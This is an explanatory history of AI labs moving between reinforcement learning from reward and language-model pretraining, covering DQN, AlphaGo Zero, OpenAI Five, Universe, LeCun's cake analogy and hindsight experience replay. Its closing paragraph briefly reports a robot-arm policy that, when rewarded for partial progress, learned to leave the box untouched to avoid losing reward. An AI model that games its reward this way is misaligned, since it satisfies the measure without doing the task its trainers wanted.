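# How AI Labs Moved Between Reinforcement Learning and Language-Model Pretraining, 2013–2026

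## Learning from reward and learning from human data

Reinforcement learning and pretraining are the two main methods AI labs have used since the early 2010s to try to build general-purpose systems. Reinforcement learning (RL) lets a system act and strengthens the behaviour that earns more reward. Pretraining has a system predict each next piece of a vast body of data, mostly human-written text. In the mid-2010s, leading labs such as DeepMind in London and OpenAI in San Francisco expected general AI to come from agents that learn by trial and reward. They then moved most of their effort to models pretrained on human text, and since 2024 they have also trained these models with RL at large scale.

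Both methods adjust a neural network, a mathematical function with thousands to trillions of numerical parameters. Training repeatedly calculates which small change to each parameter would improve a score, then makes those changes. The two methods use different scores, and an RL system generates its own data, while pretraining uses text people have already written.

### Learning from reward

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of a free course, describes reinforcement learning as a loop between an agent and an environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, takes an action, and receives a reward, a number that measures how well things are going. The environment is the setting in which the agent acts, including the available actions and their effects. The policy is the agent's rule for acting, here a neural network that gives the probability of each possible next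 action. A rollout is one complete attempt, which many papers call a "trajectory" or "episode". In an Atari video game, the environment is the game program, the actions are joystick moves and button presses, the reward is usually the change in score, and a rollout is one game.

Work on language models has added the idea of a task, which is one assignment inside an environment, with a goal and a grader that scores the attempt. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the industry for the research institute Epoch AI, give the example of a software project with a bug. The environment supplies the operating system and the tools, the goal is to fix the bug, and the grader runs the project's tests. People in the industry draw the line between environment and task loosely. In older RL usage, the reward function was part of the environment, and a task was only a starting state.

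A reward that a program can compute in this way is called a verifiable reward. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* gives a smaller example, in which a model is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20. A few lines of code extract the final number from the model's response and return 1 if it is 77, regardless of the model's reasoning.

The goal of reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected reward, that is, the highest average total reward over the rollouts it would produce. Several families of algorithms pursue that goal. The family that matters most for language models follows the policy gradient:

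$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[ \left( \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \right) \times R(\tau) \right]$$

Here θ is the network's parameters and J(θ) is the expected reward, so the left-hand side is the direction of parameter change that raises expected reward fastest. On the right, π with the subscript θ is the policy, and τ is a rollout with states s₀, s₁, … and actions a₀, a₁, … over T steps. R(τ) is the rollout's total reward. The term π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and log is the natural logarithm. The symbol 𝔼 is an average over rollouts from the current policy, and ∇ is the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to each parameter.

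The sum in the formula is the parameter change that would make the actions in one rollout more probable, and the reward multiplies that change. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, only successful rollouts contribute, and each pushes the parameters towards making its actions more probable.

Computing the full average is infeasible, so training runs the policy a limited number of times and averages over those rollouts. Ronald Williams published this estimator in 1992 under the name REINFORCE. The estimate is noisy, and OpenAI's *Part 3*, a later chapter of the same course, covers the usual remedy of subtracting a baseline, such as the agent's average reward from the current state. Rollouts that beat the baseline then become more likely and the others less likely, while the average direction of the update stays the same. GRPO, an algorithm now common for language models, computes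 its baseline from several attempts at the same task.

The probability of a rollout depends on both the policy and how the environment responds, but the environment's terms drop out of the formula. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that these terms do not depend on θ, so their gradient is zero. A trainer can therefore use the method without knowing how the game, robot or computer system works, as long as they can run it and read off a reward. This is a good part of why the method looked so general.

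### Learning from human data

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every possible next token, and, as Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, explains, repeating the prediction one token at a time produces whole passages. Pretraining adjusts the parameters to make the following loss as small as possible:

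$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

N is the number of tokens in the training text, xₜ is the token at position t, and the p term is the probability the model gave that token after seeing all the earlier ones. The loss at a position is 0 if the model gave the correct token a probability of 1, about 0.69 if it gave one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. Nobody has to label the data, because the correct answer is always the next token in the text. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng et al., 2025) describes pretraining in RL terms as behaviour cloning, in which the model copies recorded behaviour, in this case people's writing.

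In pretraining, every token provides a correction, so a thousand-token web page provides a thousand of them. A thousand-token rollout graded at the end provides only one number, which the training algorithm has to spread over everything the model did. Text is also plentiful. Lambert estimates that labs usually train a current model on 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, filtered from a pool 10 to 20 times larger. However, the loss measures only how closely the model's predictions match the text, so a model can lower it by learning arithmetic but also by learning which mistakes people tend to make.

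A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, so it is already a policy whose actions are tokens. The gradient of the pretraining loss contains the same log-probability term as the policy gradient, but in pretraining people chose the tokens, and every token counts equally instead of being weighted by reward. This is why a lab can continue training the same network with reinforcement learning after pretraining.

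Pretraining alone produces a base model. Lambert (2025) shows how one behaves in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. He gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continued the text as a document, naming George W. Bush, then moving on to the governor of Florida and a string of dated entries that read like scraps of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same Llama model further, answered in two sentences with Bush's name and the dates of his terms.

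Post-training is everything a lab does to a base model after pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token loss but trains the model on chosen examples of good output, typically questions with well-written answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) judges whole responses, with rewards from a model of human preferences. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the preference model with a program that checks the response. Lambert treats all three as standard stages of training a modern model, with SFT roughly responsible for format, RLHF for style, and verifiable rewards for performance on problems with checkable answers.

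### A task with twenty steps

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each step offers 10 options, only one option is right each time, and the grader gives 1 for getting all 20 right and 0 for anything else. This is a sparse reward, one so rare that an untrained agent almost never receives it. An untrained policy picks at random, so it succeeds with probability 10⁻²⁰. A computer making a billion attempts per second would take about 3,000 years, on average, to succeed once. Until then, R(τ) would be 0 in every rollout, so the policy gradient would be 0 and the parameters would not change.

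A policy can also have a prior, meaning whatever the model already knows or tends to do before reinforcement learning. If pretraining has left it right 80% of the time at each step, it completes all 20 steps with probability 0.8²⁰, about 1.2%, or once in about 87 attempts. That is often enough to learn from. Each success makes the right choices a little more probable, so each batch of attempts contains more successes than the last.

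| Chance of the right choice at each step | Chance of completing all 20 steps | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (random) | 10⁻²⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| 50% | 0.0001% | about 1 million |
| 70% | 0.08% | about 1,250 |
| 80% | 1.2% | about 87 |
| 90% | 12% | about 8 |

If a task has 20 steps and the model must get every one right, raising its success rate at each step from 50% to 80% cuts the average number of attempts per success by a factor of about 12,000. A modest improvement in a pretrained model can therefore make an impractical reinforcement learning problem tractable.

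Long before language models were good enough to help, RL researchers knew that random exploration can fail to find rare rewards. The "Blind Cliffwalk", a toy environment in *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015), gives a reward only after n correct moves, which a random sequence of moves achieves with probability 2⁻ⁿ. In the bit-flipping puzzle of *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), an agent has to turn one string of bits into another. Beyond 40 bits, standard algorithms fail because they have no successful attempts to learn from.

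A pretrained model can still learn nothing from RL if it never earns a reward, as Prakash and Buvanesh showed in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025). They trained a Qwen language model with 1.5 billion parameters to find a path through a star-shaped graph. On a graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, the model never produced a correct path and learned nothing from either plain RL or three existing methods designed for sparse rewards. On a graph with three branches of three nodes each, the model started at about 20% success, and all four methods worked. This is one small model on one artificial puzzle, but the algorithms were the same in both cases, and only the size of the puzzle and the starting success rate changed.

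The same two researchers then added graphs of intermediate size to the training data, and the model learned to solve the large ones with the same algorithm. Graphs with only two branches or very short paths did not help, because the model learned shortcuts that failed on the large graphs. So easier tasks can supply a missing prior. The experiment doesn't show whether they could replace pretraining, since the Qwen model had already been pretrained.

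Practitioners use thresholds close to the one in the example. Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a model to pass a new task at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. The 80% policy misses the 2–3% target but roughly meets the other, with a 52% chance of at least one success in 64 attempts and a 77% chance in 128. For smaller groups, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives a rule of thumb. If the chance of success p is small, a group of G attempts contains a usable success with probability of about G times p, so doubling a poor model's success rate roughly doubles the share of groups it can learn from.

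The arithmetic overstates the difficulty of many real tasks, which often have several routes to the goal and let an agent undo a mistake. Many games also award points along the way, so even random play earns something. Designers can add partial rewards by hand, although the bit-flipping paper described this as difficult outside toy problems.

Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. Over 100 steps, the same policy, with an 80% chance of getting each step right, would succeed about once in five billion attempts. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) proved a general version of this under simplified assumptions: if a task has n intermediate points and the policy reaches each with a fixed, independent probability p, the policy gradient's signal-to-noise ratio shrinks in proportion to p raised to the power n/2. In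 one of the paper's simulated tasks, a single success took more than 12 million samples. Its method gets around this by rewarding partial progress, measured against a reference solution, so a person or another model must have solved each task first.

### What counts as a lab's bet

The evidence for whether a lab "bet" on one method or the other comes from its flagship projects, the people it hires and moves, the compute (processor time) it uses, and its public statements. These sources are not equally reliable. Public statements are plentiful, but leaders make them partly to attract staff and investors. Flagship projects are easy to see, though labs publicise successes more readily than abandoned work. Knowing how labs divide compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning would settle most arguments, but they mostly do not disclose it. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about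 $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure, without giving that split. An experiment can show that a method worked on some problem without showing that the result changed anyone's budget.

The dates in the table show when each approach received most of the visible effort. The periods overlap because work on game-playing agents continued after 2018 and pretraining never stopped. For the last period, Lambert names o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first successful deployments of training with verifiable rewards.

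| Years | Main method | Landmark result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2018 | Reinforcement learning, mostly in games | DeepMind's DQN learns Atari games from screen images (2013); DeepMind's AlphaGo beats the Go champion Lee Sedol (2016) |
| 2018–2022 | Pretraining of ever larger language models | OpenAI's GPT-3 picks up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt (2020) |
| 2022–2024 | Pretraining, with RLHF as a finishing stage | OpenAI releases ChatGPT (2022) |
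| 2024–2026 | Large-scale reinforcement learning on pretrained models | OpenAI's o1 (2024) and the Chinese lab DeepSeek's R1 (2025) write out long reasoning before they answer |

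## Game-playing agents as the planned route to general AI, 2013–2018

DeepMind and OpenAI both started from the idea that an agent that could teach itself many different games would be a step towards one that could learn anything. David Silver wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (June 2016) that DeepMind wanted artificial agents with a human level of "performance and generality", and that its agents learned "solely from rewards or punishments".

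OpenAI (2016) published its own goals three days later, in a post by Ilya Sutskever, Greg Brockman, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. One goal was to "solve a wide variety of games using a single agent", because games are "virtual mini-worlds that are very diverse". The founders credited DeepMind's results as the inspiration, and planned to measure progress towards intelligence by how well one agent did across a large set of environments. They also planned to build a household robot and an agent that could follow instructions in ordinary language, and expected the language agent to need new learning algorithms.

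The plan rested on an old definition of intelligence as the ability to succeed at a wide range of tasks. *A New AI Evaluation Cosmos* (Hernández-Orallo, Baroni and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that the reinforcement learning loop is so general that seemingly any task fits into it. If so, an algorithm that can learn any game from its score might learn any task from a reward. Games were also practical for research. A game is a program, so a lab can run thousands of copies and restart them at will. The program also keeps score, and researchers can compare its results with those of human players. Most other tasks offer far fewer of these advantages.

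### Atari games from pixels

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presented DeepMind's deep Q-network, or DQN. The policy gradient described in the previous section adjusts a policy directly. DQN instead learns to estimate how much each action is worth, and the policy follows from the estimates. The quantity Q*(s, a) is the highest total future reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s. A factor γ, slightly below 1, shrinks each reward a little for every step of delay. An agent with the exact values would play perfectly by always choosing the action with the highest one. The values obey the Bellman equation:

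$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right]$$

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and a′ stands for the actions available there. DQN starts with a poor estimate of Q. It calculates the right-hand side from the network's own estimates and uses the result as the target for the left-hand side. Suppose the network's estimate for "move left" is 4, the move earns 1 point, and the estimate for the best next action is 5. If γ is 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so training raises the estimate for "move left" from 4 towards 5.95.

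Because the targets come from the network, they shift as it learns, and earlier researchers had shown that Q-learning with neural networks could diverge. Consecutive frames of a game are also nearly identical, which makes them poor training data. Mnih and colleagues addressed this with experience replay, storing the agent's most recent million frames and training on small random samples of them, so each update mixed old and new situations. DeepMind's 2015 version of DQN, published in *Nature*, also computed the targets from a copy of the network that was updated only periodically, according to Papernotes' *Nature DQN*, a summary of that paper.

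The 2013 network received the last four screens, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and produced one value for each joystick action. It had no description of the game's objects or rules. The team used the same design for seven games, with one change for Space Invaders. The agent normally saw every fourth frame, but there it saw every third, because the lasers blink at a rate that made them invisible at the usual setting. The team trained a separate network for each game on 10 million frames, which is about 46 hours of play at the console's 60 frames a second, or nearly eight days if the count covers only the frames the agent saw. The human expert had about two hours of practice per game.

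| Game | Random play | DQN (average) | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Q\*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 |

DQN beat the human expert on three games but fell far short on Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Mnih and colleagues said these games were harder because they require strategies over long time scales.

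The *Nature* version was tested on 49 games. It outperformed earlier machine learning methods on 43 of them and reached more than 75% of a professional player's level on over half, according to *From Pixels to Actions* by Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), both at DeepMind. They called it the first demonstration of a "general purpose learning agent" that could go from raw pixels to actions, and imagined the Google app using this kind of technology to plan a backpacking trip. The results don't support that leap, because each trained network could play only one game, even though the algorithm was general across Atari games, and planning a backpacking trip has no emulator to train in and no score to learn from.

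Even on Atari games, DQN's performance depended on how often a game awarded points. Silver reported that it scored 0% of the human level on Montezuma's Revenge, which rarely awards them. *Playing Atari Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Human Checkpoint Replay* (Hosu and Rebedea, 2016) made substantial progress on this game and on Private Eye by starting the agent from positions that human players had reached. Silver also reported a breakthrough on Montezuma's Revenge that relied partly on intrinsic motivation, an extra reward for exploring. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), an agent succeeded across a standard set of 57 Atari games only in 2020, with an added controller that managed learning in the different games.

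### Go, with and without human games

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* describes how DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, worked. A policy network first learned to predict the moves of human experts, then improved through policy-gradient reinforcement learning. A value network learned to predict the winner from a board position, using games the policy network played against itself. During a match, a search program used both networks to look ahead. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, by four games to one, in March 2016. Reinforcement learning built on the prior AlphaGo learned from expert games, which is broadly the order in which labs now train reasoning models.

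AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, started from random parameters and used no human games. One network takes a board position and gives a probability p for each move and a value v, its estimate of who will win. Training repeats three steps:

1. **Search.** For each move, the program simulates 1,600 continuations with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. At every position in a simulation it picks the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that the move has led to so far. U is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N counts earlier visits. The bonus favours moves the network rates as probable and fades as the search revisits them.
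2. **Play.** The program chooses its move according to how often the search visited each option. These visit shares, written π, usually pick much stronger moves than the network's raw probabilities.
3. **Learn.** The rules decide the winner z, which is +1 or −1 from the current player's side. Training moves v towards z and p towards π, and the improved network then guides the next round of searches.

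The third step minimises this loss, in which the last term only keeps the parameters small:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top} \log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The middle term has the same form as the pretraining loss in the previous section, except that its targets come from a search instead of human text. This loop largely avoids the sparse-reward problem. Every game produces a winner, even between two players moving at random, and an opponent of equal strength keeps the results informative as the program improves. The search also gives a correction at every move instead of one number per game.

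After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the older program used 48. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master by 89 to 11. The second result is more informative because Master used the same algorithm and architecture but added human games and hand-designed features. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict expert moves. That network predicted the moves better than AlphaGo Zero's did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

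*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) concluded that pure reinforcement learning was "fully feasible, even in the most challenging of domains", and argued that training on expert data might limit a system's performance. In DeepMind's announcement of AlphaGo Zero, Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote that the method was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". They hoped similar techniques would help with protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. The result could easily be read as proof that AI did not need human data, an idea Silver later returned to.

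*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) strengthened the case two months later. Its program, AlphaZero, used nearly the same algorithm and settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. It played 100 games against a leading program in each.

| Game | Games of self-play | Training time | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
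|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 | – | 40 |

The training times were short because DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and another 64 to train the networks. In chess, the system played about 1,360 games a second, and one chip would have needed about five years to play all the chess games.

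These experiments are strong evidence that programs can learn Go, chess and shogi without human games, but this is partly because of how the games work. AlphaZero was given the rules, so its search could compute the exact position after any move. Both players see the whole board, and the rules determine who won. A lab can therefore generate as many correctly scored games as its computers can play, and human records add little that the program can't produce itself. Writing an email to a customer is different because there are no exact rules for predicting the reply or scoring the email.

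DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so chess skill did not help with shogi. The systems also relied heavily on search, which needs an exact simulator at every move. AlphaGo Zero had an Elo rating of 5,185 with search, on a scale where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. When its network played its most probable move without search, it rated 3,055, slightly below the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui.

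### OpenAI Gym

OpenAI released Gym, a free toolkit for reinforcement learning research, in April 2016. Its environments, which included Atari games, simulated robots and text puzzles, all used the same interface, so researchers could try one algorithm on all of them and post the results on public scoreboards. *OpenAI Gym* (2016) states that general algorithms could now do well on difficult problems without problem-specific engineering. Gym became the de facto standard, according to *Gymnasium* (2024), a paper on its successor. OpenAI also planned to build a measure of intelligence from Gym.

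Other companies also built similar platforms, including DeepMind Lab's 3D mazes and Microsoft's Malmo, which is set in the game Minecraft. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues doubted that all these tasks together tested general ability, describing them as a collection with "no clear criteria for inclusion, exclusion, or relative weight". At a December 2016 workshop they reported on, researchers broadly agreed that a test of general AI needs tasks the system did not meet in training. The Atari results came from agents playing the same game they had trained on. That month, OpenAI launched Universe, a much larger set of environments, and acknowledged that agents "don't carry their experience along with them to new tasks", as bit-tech's *OpenAI launches Universe training platform* reported.

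### OpenAI Five and the case for scale

OpenAI's biggest game project was on Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five players fight over a map. OpenAI (2018) explained, "The hope is that systems which solve complex video games will be highly general." According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), the game is difficult partly because it lasts about 45 minutes and takes around 20,000 decisions, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. Each decision is also a choice among 8,000 to 80,000 actions, and players can see only the parts of the map near their team's units and buildings.

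The system, OpenAI Five, ran five copies of one network, one for each character, or "hero". It started from random parameters and used neither human games nor search. OpenAI trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization, a policy-gradient method that keeps each update small. The network played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against older ones, so that it would still be able to beat earlier strategies. By June 2018 it was playing 180 years of Dota every day, on 256 GPUs and 128,000 CPU cores.

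A reward for winning alone would arrive once in 20,000 decisions, so OpenAI also rewarded things that human players track, such as wealth, kills and deaths, a practice called reward shaping. In a test on a simpler one-against-one version of the game, training with a reward only for winning or losing was about ten times slower and reached semi-professional level, well below the best bot with shaped rewards. Berner and colleagues judged the extra signals important to success in the full game. Human knowledge therefore came in through both the reward and the scripts that chose which items to buy. AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II agent of the same period, took some of its knowledge from people more directly, because its training drew on statistics from human replays, as Berner and colleagues note.

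In June 2018, OpenAI Five won two of its first three games against each of two teams, one amateur and one semi-professional. That August it lost at The International, Dota's main championship. OpenAI kept training the same model, with eight times more compute in total, and on April 13, 2019, it beat the world champions, OG, by two games to none. In four days of public play that followed, it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human side abandoned the game. Twenty-nine teams beat it at least once, so a determined opponent could find weaknesses.

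OpenAI Five had by then played about 45,000 years of Dota 2 over ten months. Its training took 770 petaflop/s-days of compute, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. It took that much partly because the system was still being built during training. When Berner and colleagues repeated the training from scratch with the finished design, it took two months and a fifth of the compute, and the new agent won over 98% of games against the original.

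OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which breaks a long task into sub-goals. But around the time of the OG match it wrote that "the fundamental improvement we needed for this problem was scale". Brockman, then its chief technology officer, had made the broader claim in Quartz's *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team with inhuman precision* that "as long as the AI can explore, it will learn, given enough time." Most of the difficulty is in getting the AI to explore productively. Self-play and shaped rewards achieved this in Dota, but DQN's random moves did not in Montezuma's Revenge.

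The agent's skill was also narrower than the match results suggest, since it played only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25, but the agent was not learning the new heroes fast enough to reach professional level in time. It read the game's state as a table of numbers, because rendering the pixels for every training game would have taken many times more compute. More than twenty times, the game or the network design changed and the team had to transfer the old parameters into a new network and keep training.

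Berner and colleagues limited their claim to contests between two teams that a lab can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. OpenAI accepted that this much experience "can be impractical outside of a game or simulated environment". Its best counterexample was a robotic hand that learned to turn a block entirely in simulation and then turned a real one. Skills can therefore transfer from simulation to the real world when engineers can build a good enough simulator, which they could do for a block in a hand but not for a conversation or an office job, where the environment includes other people's responses.

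## LeCun's cake analogy and the problems of learning from reward alone, 2016–2019

In December 2016, OpenAI released Universe, its broadest attempt yet to train a general agent by reward. The same week, Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, argued at the NIPS machine learning conference in Barcelona that reward supplies only a tiny part of the information a learning machine needs. OpenAI dropped Universe within about 16 months, and reinforcement learning researchers began to write openly about why the method was so hard to use.

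### OpenAI's Universe

An agent in Universe used a computer as a person does, receiving the pixels on the screen and sending back key presses and mouse movements through remote-desktop software. Because this needed no access to a program's internals, any program could in principle become an environment. The launch post, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), described a first release with 1,000 Flash games, the Atari games and 80 small browser tasks called Mini World of Bits. The browser tasks ranged from clicking a particular button to answering a message in a simulated email program. OpenAI had also started on more realistic tasks, such as searching for a flight on a recorded copy of a booking site.

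OpenAI wanted a single agent that could use its experience in some environments to master unfamiliar ones quickly, which it said would be "a major step towards general intelligence". It was following the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs on which the error rate of image-recognition programs had fallen from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016. On launch day, OpenAI's Jack Clark wrote in issue 19 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that environments and computation were AI's "new strategic battleground", replacing static datasets.

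Rewards were a problem from the start. An Atari emulator can read the score from the game's memory, but each Flash game stores its score differently, so OpenAI trained a separate neural network to read the number off the screen. Only 100 of the 1,000 Flash games had a reward at launch. The other 900 were useful for recording human play but had no reward for a reinforcement learning agent to learn from.

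The first results were mixed. One agent learned Pong in an hour and scored +17 on a scale from −21 to 21, while human players scored −11 because the game ran at four times normal speed. Reinforcement learning also worked on several racing games. Some browser tasks were too hard to solve by trial and error, so OpenAI solved them by training agents to copy recorded human demonstrations. It had also found demonstrations "extremely useful" for giving an agent a sensible policy before reinforcement learning began. These results already suggested that web tasks called for a prior learned from people.

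OpenAI's *Universe* code repository now opens with a notice that the Retro library replaces it. The same notice appears on OpenAI's *universe-starter-agent* (2016), an example agent whose code last changed on April 7, 2018, so OpenAI had given up on Universe by then. OpenAI's *Gym Retro* covers about 1,000 classic video games and computes rewards from variables in each game's memory. Unlike Universe, it does not include websites or aim to work with any program. OpenAI archived Retro in May 2026.

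### The cake analogy

LeCun said that if intelligence is a cake, unsupervised learning is the bulk of it, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry, as Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) recounts. In supervised learning, people label the data, for example by marking a photograph as a car. In unsupervised learning, the machine has only the data. LeCun, in *A Path to AI*, a set of slides from January 2017, put numbers on the three:

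| Kind of learning | What the machine predicts | Feedback | Part of the cake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | One reward number, once in a while | A few bits for some samples | Cherry |
| Supervised | A category or a few numbers for each input | 10 to 10,000 bits per sample | Icing |
| Unsupervised, or predictive | Any part of the input from any other part | Millions of bits per sample | The sponge |

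The numbers mattered because LeCun wanted to train large networks, and he argued that the more information a machine has to predict from each sample, the larger it can be. He quoted an estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that the brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds. That leaves 100,000 connections to set per second of life. Rewards and labels arrive far too slowly for this, so Hinton concluded that most learning must come from perception itself. The estimate assumes that experience sets most of the connections, although evolution supplies some of the brain's structure.

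LeCun added that he meant no "jab at RL", since his own laboratory worked on it and had won a 2016 competition for agents playing the shooting game Doom. He still thought reinforcement learning without a predictive model of the environment worked in games but not in the real world. He also cautioned that the millions of bits were "unreliable".

His main example of predictive learning was guessing the next frames of a video. He considered generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones, "extremely promising" for this. He listed filling in missing words as one example among several. By October 2019, in *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning*, LeCun (2019) rated predicting missing text as "works great" and predicting missing parts of images as "so-so", and said video prediction was far from solved. He had been right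 that predictive learning would matter most, but it first worked well on language rather than video.

At a chip conference in San Francisco in February 2019, LeCun had also renamed unsupervised learning "self-supervised" learning, because the data itself supplies the correction. He kept the numbers on his slide but changed its title, from how much information the machine needs to predict to how much it "is given" during learning.

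### What a bit of feedback is worth

A short calculation shows how large the gap is. Suppose an agent plays a game and learns only whether it won. If its chance of winning is p, the result carries on average this many bits of information:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

A win-or-loss reward carries an average of 1 bit of information per game when the agent wins half its games, 0.08 bits when it wins one in a hundred, and about 0.00002 bits when it wins one in a million. The signal is therefore weakest for a beginner facing a sparse reward and strongest against an equal opponent, as in self-play.

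A page of text is about 650 tokens long. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, a model that knows nothing about language receives log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits, from each correct token, which comes to about 10,000 bits for the page. A better model that typically gives the correct token a probability of one quarter receives 2 bits per token, or 1,300 for the page. Even for the better model, the page carries at least 1,300 times as much information as the game result.

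Images widen the gap. A Universe screen had 1,024 by 768 pixels, so at the usual 24 bits per pixel, one frame holds about 19 million bits. The agent could receive 60 frames a second. It used them to choose its actions but learned whether those actions were good only from the score, so almost none of the information on the screen was used to correct it.

However, these figures count every bit, including many that are useless for learning. A screen of random static also holds 19 million bits, and nobody can learn anything from predicting it. Even in a real game, few of the bits in each frame are new. In text, many bits go into choices that hardly matter, such as whether a writer used "big" or "large". A reward contains far fewer bits, but it measures what the trainer wants and applies to something the agent did itself. If a model can already write two plausible fixes for a bug, one test result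 may help it more than another page about programming.

A network also can't store everything it reads. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel calculated that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which trained on about 15 trillion tokens, has room for about 0.07 bits per token. At that rate the 650-token page leaves about 45 bits, still far more than a win or a loss provides but far fewer than 10,000. The cake analogy is therefore better evidence about how to fill a very large network with knowledge than about how to teach it to do a particular task well.

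### Abbeel's reply and hindsight experience replay

Researchers at DeepMind answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, to argue that an agent can receive many rewards. Synced reported that Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor, showed the picture in his talk at NIPS 2017 and joked that he preferred a cake with a lot of cherries. His serious answer was a method that he and colleagues at OpenAI had published that July in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, the paper with the bit-flipping puzzle.

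Imagine a hockey player who shoots at a net and misses to the right. A standard algorithm learns only that the shot failed. But the same shot would have scored if the net had stood further to the right, so it is a perfect example of how to hit that other spot. Hindsight experience replay puts this into practice in four steps:

1. **Attempt.** The policy receives a goal along with the state and tries to reach it. Every step that ends short of the goal earns −1.
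2. **Relabel.** The program stores each step in memory with the original goal, then stores it again with a goal that the attempt did reach, such as its final state.
3. **Score again.** Under the new goal, the last step was a success and earns 0 instead of −1.
4. **Train.** The network learns from both versions.

This works because the goal affects only what the agent chooses to do, not how the environment responds, so the record of events remains correct under any goal. But it needs an algorithm that can learn from actions chosen for a different purpose. DQN can do this, while the basic policy gradient assumes the current policy chose the actions.

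In the bit-flipping puzzle, DQN alone succeeded with strings of up to 13 bits, which have 8,192 possible settings, while DQN with hindsight replay succeeded with 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ settings. The team then tested a simulated robot arm on three tasks: pushing a box to a point on a table, sliding a puck to a point out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. The algorithm solved all three almost perfectly with hindsight replay and none without it. The team then moved the lifting policy to a real robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After retraining with small random errors in the box's position, it succeeded in all five.

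Partial rewards did worse. When the team rewarded the arm for bringing the object closer to its target, the arm failed at all three tasks, with or without hindsight replay. In some runs it learned to leave the box alone, because pushing the box the wrong way lowered its reward.

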